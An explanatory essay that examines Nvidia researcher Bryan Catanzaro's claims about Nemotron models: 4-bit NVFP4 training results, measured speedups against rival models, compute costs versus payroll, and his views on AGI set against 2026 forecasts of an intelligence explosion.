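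These errors can make training diverge, meaning the loss rises instead of falling. Training calculates a gradient for each parameter, a number that determines the direction and size of the parameter's next change. Many gradients are tiny, and one very large value can cause the rest of its block to round to zero. Rounding errors that tend in the same direction also build up over many updates.

Nvidia's researchers describe their remedies in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). In the calculations that produce the gradients, they spread large values over a block before rounding. They also round gradients randomly, turning 2.65 into 3 in 65% of cases and into 2 in the rest, so that the errors average out. Training diverged when every layer did its multiplications in 4 bits, so they kept about 15% of the layers, mostly near the end of the network, at higher precision. They stored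 the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits.

They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens with this method, and trained the same model with 8-bit numbers for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, at 62.58% and 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at math (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse at code (56.7% against 59.5%), though the researchers suspect noise in the code result.

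Measuring how much time this saved was not a goal of the study. Under the same rough scaling law, training would need to run about 35% faster to make up for a loss 1.5% higher. By Amdahl's law, 4-bit numbers would achieve this if they doubled the speed of the multiplications and changed nothing else, as long as multiplications took up slightly more than half of the training time.

Better training recipes may shrink the quality penalty. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that Nvidia's recipe raised the loss by 0.94% relative to 16-bit training, and that a modified recipe reduced that increase to 0.59%. But those models had at most seven billion parameters, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), which also compares recipes, leaves open whether its conclusions apply to larger runs. The best evidence at larger scale comes from Nvidia's own models.

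Nvidia pretrained Super mainly with 4-bit multiplication, on 25 trillion tokens. By the end, the gradients for 7% of its parameters were exactly zero. The researchers tried switching a copy to 8-bit numbers after 19 trillion tokens. The copy's loss improved, but its test accuracy did not, so they stayed with 4-bit multiplication.

The researchers had more trouble with Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. As a substitute for a full 16-bit run, they switched a copy to 16-bit numbers at three points and found that the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. But training diverged twice. The first time, after about eight trillion tokens, it diverged because they had tried to save time by adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. They solved the problem by going back to an earlier copy and to 32 bits.

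They never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching to 16-bit numbers did not stop it, which makes 4-bit arithmetic a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since the model had trained in 4-bit until then. They went back about a trillion tokens, began the final phase of training early, and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens. So although Catanzaro expects faster designs to train on more data, Ultra trained on five trillion fewer tokens than Super.

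Running a finished model in four bits seems to lower its scores only slightly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Ultra 47.7 points in 4-bit form and 48.2 in 16-bit form. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of a newer model kept 99% of the 16-bit score in the median test, but only 90% on Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. On another test the 4-bit version scored 11% higher, so some of these differences are probably noise.

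### How much faster the models are

On the podcast, Catanzaro said that Nemotron Nano 2 was "about six to 20 times faster" than equally intelligent models on the same hardware. The model's report gives a range of three to 6.3 times in a comparison with one rival, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so his lowest figure is close to the report's highest. He did not explain the figure of 20, but he may have been thinking of another rival or of longer texts, since a hybrid model's advantage grows with text length.

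The hardware probably helped too. Nvidia used one A10G, a GPU with only 22 gibibytes of memory, and had cut Nano 2 from 12 billion parameters to nine billion so it could handle long texts on that chip. When memory is limited, a model with a small cache can serve more requests at once.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and the reports on Super and Ultra give similar comparisons:

| Nemotron model | Rival | Speedup | Tokens in / out | GPU |
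|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano 2 | Qwen3-8B | 3 to 6.3 times | 1,000 / 8,000 and 8,000 / 16,000 | A10G |
| 3 Nano | GPT-OSS-20B | 2.2 times | 8,000 / 16,000 | H200 |
| 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 times | 8,000 / 16,000 | H200 |
| 3 Super | GPT-OSS-120B | up to 2.2 times | 8,000 / 64,000 | B200 |
| 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | up to 7.5 times | 8,000 / 64,000 | B200 |
| 3 Ultra | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.6 times | 8,000 / 64,000 | GB200 |
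| 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 times | 8,000 / 64,000 | GB200 |
| 3 Ultra | GLM-5.1 | 5.9 times | 8,000 / 64,000 | GB200 |

Nvidia made all these measurements on its own GPUs, with long answers, which suit a hybrid model. It also ran Qwen3.5-122B in 16-bit arithmetic, which probably accounts for part of the 7.5-fold difference. It ran Ultra with its own serving software, TensorRT-LLM, and the three rival models with the open-source vLLM.

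The models may also differ in intelligence. Nvidia describes Super's accuracy as comparable to that of Qwen3.5-122B, but DeepLearning.AI's *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Super scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's index and Qwen scored 42. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is sounder, because Super scored higher than that model and also produced more tokens per second, 442 to 278.

A model can also save time by writing less. Cohen, Nvidia's vice president of applied research, noted that reaching an equally good answer in 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000 is a fivefold speedup. If the model also writes 600 tokens a second instead of 100, the answer takes 3.3 seconds instead of 100, which is 30 times faster.

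The gains multiply like this only if they are independent. If the faster model needs 4,000 tokens to match the 2,000-token answer, the total gain drops to 15-fold. Other parts of the job may not speed up at all. If the job also includes ten seconds of waiting for a search engine, the total time falls from 110 seconds to about 13, an eightfold improvement. Throughput figures can also mislead because they count the tokens for all users together. A company can increase throughput by serving more people at once, so each GPU may produce 30 times as many answers without any user getting one 30 times sooner.

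### Ultra and the strongest models

Outside measurements confirm that Ultra is fast for a model of its ability, but its speed depends on which service runs it. Artificial Analysis recorded over 400 tokens a second on one service before the model's release. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reports more than 300 on another, and DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* puts it at about 183.

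Ultra was less capable than the leading models even when it was new. In June 2026 it scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 54 for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and 61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis ran this evaluation in partnership with Nvidia, so it is unlikely to be biased against Ultra. Nvidia had described Ultra's accuracy as on a par with Kimi K2.6's, but Ultra scored six points lower on the index.

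The best models have since moved further ahead. Claude Fable 5 took first place later that June. By September its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, had a score of 53 from Artificial Analysis, three points above Fable 5 and tied for the lead with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so that score is not comparable with Ultra's 48. The leading open models were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both Chinese.

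The size of such gaps depends on what the index includes. In June, Artificial Analysis gave 20% of the weight to a test of real-world work tasks, 16% to Terminal-Bench and only 4% to avoiding false answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Claude Fable 5 in July but three points behind on the September version of the index. In July, Sol cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Many customers would accept a score one or even three points lower for that price, but not if they had a problem that only the best model could solve.

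These rankings cannot show whether faster designs end up more capable for the same money, because the companies had different budgets, data and methods. A direct test would train a fast design and a slow one on equal budgets. Nvidia's 4-bit study came fairly close, but both versions trained on the same number of tokens instead of for the same amount of computing time, so the 4-bit model did not get the extra training that Catanzaro expects speed to make possible.

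## How fast and how far he expects AI to go

Catanzaro expects faster designs to win, but he has not said when, or how capable the winners will be. In the January 2026 interview, Lambert asked him for a prediction about open models in the year ahead. Catanzaro said he didn't think he was very good at predictions but was good at knowing what he believed in, and then listed his beliefs without giving a date for any of them.

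Catanzaro expects progress to continue. He told Interconnects that as people find new ways to apply compute to AI, they "discover new forms of scaling laws", which make AI more useful and therefore more widespread. Three months later, at HumanX, he listed four such laws.

He also expects AI to develop faster where people share their work. On Nvidia's podcast, he argued that organizations that can tell each other very little reinvent each other's methods. Nvidia had this problem internally when several teams were building language models separately. He told Interconnects that *k* independent efforts need *k* times the GPUs. By the same arithmetic, if five companies each use 1,000 GPUs to discover the same training trick, together they use 5,000 GPUs to discover it.

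Sharing helps researchers. Cohen said that Nvidia's groups often test an idea on another company's open model and then publish the result. But the highest-scoring models of 2026 were closed, and the companies that made them can read open research as easily as anyone else. So openness may speed up the whole field without putting open models in the lead.

At HumanX, he spoke of everyone becoming the chief executive of "their own company, full of AIs". He gave no date for this either. The estimates in The Shortcut's article, "probably sooner than you think" and "a few years out", are the reporter's.

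### An older forecast about games

Catanzaro made more specific forecasts in 2023, at a roundtable on game graphics hosted by the video channel Digital Foundry. Neowin's *NVIDIA envisions DLSS 10 as a full neural rendering system* reports that he imagined a tenth version of DLSS, "in the far future", that would do all the rendering with neural networks. The game engine, the software that keeps track of the game's world, would give the network a description of the scene, and the network would draw it.

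Nvidia showed a crude version of full neural rendering in 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hints at DLSS 10 Delivering Full Neural Rendering*, a standard game engine supplied the objects and their positions, and a neural network produced everything on the screen. Catanzaro admitted that the result was far below the quality of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a game known for its graphics.

He also predicted, according to TechPowerUp, that real-time graphics would rely more and more on AI, and this has held up. By January 2026, on his count, AI was producing fifteen of every sixteen pixels. (A GPU reaches that share if, for example, it renders one frame in four and only a quarter of the pixels in that frame.) But conventional rendering still supplied the sixteenth pixel, and neural networks used it to generate the others. Full neural rendering, which he had forecast for the far future, had not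 yet arrived.

At the same roundtable, he doubted that anyone would type a paragraph about a cyberpunk game and get one as good as *Cyberpunk 2077*. He expected AI to take over the drawing while people still designed the game. He sees AI's role in the rest of the economy similarly. His doubts are not always reliable, though, as in 2016 he wondered whether Nvidia had already finished growing.

### Chips, power and data centers

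At HumanX, Catanzaro named some limits on the pace of AI. The world can build only so many chips and data centers at once, and find only so much power for them. Nvidia also has to settle its chip designs years ahead, for kinds of AI that don't fully exist yet. "We're always on the brink of disaster," he said. If the company guesses wrong, it can't correct the mistake as fast as AI research moves.

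So far these limits have slowed growth without stopping it. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI counted all the chips sold up to mid-2026 and attributed the increase largely to newer chips. If total computing power grew about 2.5-fold, as it would with steady growth in sales, newer chips must have been about 1.8 times better at running agents for the same nominal computing power. Catanzaro hopes for this sort of gain from efficiency, but Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

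These rates give a rough idea of when everyone could have a company of AIs. Ten agents working an eight-hour day might write about 700 times as many tokens as one person's chatbot. If every chatbot user switched to ten agents and the compute needed per token stayed the same, capacity would have to grow about 700-fold. That would take a little over four years at 4.6-fold a year, or a little over seven at 2.5-fold. More efficient models would shorten the wait, while agents that read a lot of files would lengthen it. The supply of chips seems more likely to delay the future he describes by some years than to prevent it.

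### What his team spends on compute

In April 2026 Catanzaro told a reporter that for his team, the cost of compute was "far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, a story about companies that spend more on AI than on salaries, quoted only that sentence from him and did not explain what the compute was for.

Other outlets drew broader claims from Catanzaro's remark. Rogelberg's Fortune article *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* (2026) presented it as evidence that AI costs companies more than the people they employ. The headline attributed to Catanzaro the claim that AI "is more expensive than paying human workers". PC Gamer's headline, *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'*, replaced "compute" with "AI workers", although the article points out that he may have meant the total bill rather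 than the cost of a given amount of work.

Catanzaro probably meant the total compute bill, because his team trains models, which takes a great deal of compute whether or not AI does anybody's job. He said on NVIDIA's podcast that twenty years ago a single graduate student could build a leading computer vision model, whereas the best results now need "industrial scale equipment". A compute bill larger than the team's payroll therefore wouldn't show that AI is an expensive substitute for employees. Some of the team's compute may go to AI coding tools, but he didn't say so.

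AI is more expensive than a worker only if it costs more to finish the same job. Suppose a person does a task for $100. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs another $10, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $60 on average, so AI is cheaper, even if the company orders so many of these tasks that its AI bill exceeds its payroll. If only a quarter of the attempts succeed, each success costs $120 and the person is cheaper. Keith Lee, an economist Rogelberg interviewed, similarly says that AI has to become more predictable as well as cheaper.

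Prices will probably fall. Rogelberg cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters will drop by more than 90% in four years. But if a company pays a tenth as much per task and runs twenty times as many tasks, its bill doubles. Catanzaro's team could therefore keep spending more on compute than on people long after AI becomes cheaper than people for the same work.

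### AI as infrastructure

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts improving so quickly that it transforms society beyond recognition. People often link it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match humans at most mental work. Catanzaro brought up the subject himself in January 2026, saying he doesn't share some people's belief that once someone declares AGI, the world will be different forever and all humans will have lost their jobs.

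He thinks intelligence takes too many forms for that. Whenever people try to define it, they find more kinds that the definition leaves out. A model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is an extraordinary achievement, he said, but it doesn't take his job, because he doesn't solve math problems all day. He also jokes that a company replacing its chief executive would not do well to choose by IQ test or exam scores.

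He compares intelligence to potential energy, which does nothing until something releases it. An organization has to apply AI to its own problems, using data and ways of working that outsiders don't know. This is why he describes AI as infrastructure. Shops and hospitals use the internet very differently, and each could work out its own uses because the internet was built on open technologies. He expects AI to "turbocharge" existing institutions and to create uses that nobody has thought of yet.

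Adoption figures give this some support. Federal Reserve data cited by Rogelberg show that only about 18% of companies had adopted AI tools by the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. But companies can move fast when they want to. Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI coding tools, with leaderboards for the keenest users, and by April it had spent its whole 2026 budget for them.

Catanzaro's wish for companies to train open models on their private data weakens his argument from secrets. A model that has learned a company's secrets no longer needs an employee to supply them, and an agent with access to the files could work out where to apply its intelligence. The joke about the chief executive shows that exam scores, including AI's, are a poor guide to who can run a company, but it doesn't show that AI lacks the other qualities.

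Catanzaro also rejects an extreme version of the idea, in which AI makes everyone obsolete on a single day. Someone who doubts that can still expect AI to replace a great many people over ten years. The people who announce these milestones don't seem to mean what he describes either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", a claim that *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes. Lockwood's notes in *From Jensen Huang* quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that AGI is already here. He was answering a question that defined AGI as an AI able to build a billion-dollar company, and he pointed out that the definition didn't require the company to last.

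### The case for a sudden break

The more serious argument for a break is that if AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help make better AI, which will then be better at research. Suppose human researchers take a year to double the efficiency of AI training, and each doubling lets AI do the research twice as fast. In this scenario, called an intelligence explosion, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and the total time never passes two years, however many doublings there are. But if each doubling is also twice as hard to achieve as the last, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at one doubling a year.

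Forecasters have recently moved towards the faster case. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when AI might automate AI research, said its timelines had hardly changed. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

By November 10 the AI Futures Project had shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research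 at one lab. That is a narrow base for such a large change, but the argument depends on this feedback.

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change in his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason.

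That progress has been astonishing. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). In December, an Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. These problems are far harder than Olympiad problems, and solving them is research, which is closer to the daily work of Catanzaro's team.

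His views on compute provide one of the better objections to an intelligence explosion. AIs doing research would need GPUs for their experiments, just as human researchers do. If half of all research time goes to waiting for experiments to run, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the pace. The usual reply is that better researchers would choose more useful experiments, and that every gain in efficiency would let them run more experiments on the same chips. How much this would help is an open question.

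### Checkable work and other work

Others hold views closer to Catanzaro's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will determine its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

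Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected a slower transition, has also shortened his timeline. In 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu said AGI was about three decades away. In a debate in November 2026, his median estimate for full automation was 2040. He still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, well below the AI Futures Project's figures.

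Most of this disagreement is about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. Formal proofs suit trial and error because a computer can check every attempt, though models still often fail. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 math problems, and its October 2026 release contained solutions or progress on 372 of them. Running a hospital has no such automatic check. A manager may not know for a year whether a reorganization worked, and more GPUs will not shorten that wait.

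AI research lies somewhere between the two. Much of it comes down to numbers, such as a model's loss or its speed. Catanzaro told Interconnects that his team relies on "integration studies", which put perhaps a hundred ideas together and measure whether the model is better than before. An AI could do a lot of that. But by his account, what slowed Nemotron down was that its teams worked separately, and it improved once they agreed to build one model, with a named person responsible for each of about twenty areas. Persuading talented people to give up their own projects is not a problem with a checkable answer. (A company whose researchers were all AIs might not have the problem at all.)

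People who expect an explosion can argue that automated researchers will find ways to train AI on open-ended work such as management, perhaps with good simulations or with models that learn from far fewer examples. Their case doesn't require skill at mathematics to carry over to management by itself. Catanzaro's view depends on such methods being hard to find, or slow to use because the world provides feedback slowly. The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because they all come from mathematics, where work is especially easy to check. Rapid improvement at work that machines can't grade would be much stronger evidence for a break.

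### Steady compute and sudden change

Catanzaro's belief that more compute will keep making AI more intelligent is broadly consistent with gradual change if compute grows smoothly. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. That increase lowers a model's loss by about 11% under the rough scaling law for pretraining.

But he also expects better methods and new kinds of scaling, and these can come in bursts, as OpenAI's pretraining gains did in early 2026. If AI learns to find such methods itself, his view includes no reason for the pace to stay the same. A faster model could also use some of its extra thinking to make the next model faster.

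His claim that compute and intelligence are the same thing is also in some tension with his claim that intelligence has many forms. More compute may improve one form a lot and another hardly at all, as when longer reasoning made Llama-Nemotron much better at mathematics but left its instruction-following almost unchanged. The two claims are compatible if compute can improve any form of intelligence once someone has found a way to train it. In that case, though, the many forms of intelligence are things left to work on and don't limit how far AI can go.

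His doubts about how quickly society will adapt are therefore more convincing than his doubts about AI's abilities. He could expect AI research to speed up sharply and still think hospitals and shops would need years to reorganize around the results. He also spoke in January 2026, ten months before the Riemann proof and the new forecasts. If Patel is right and AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, organizations will still have to put it to use, but they may not need people to work out how to do so.
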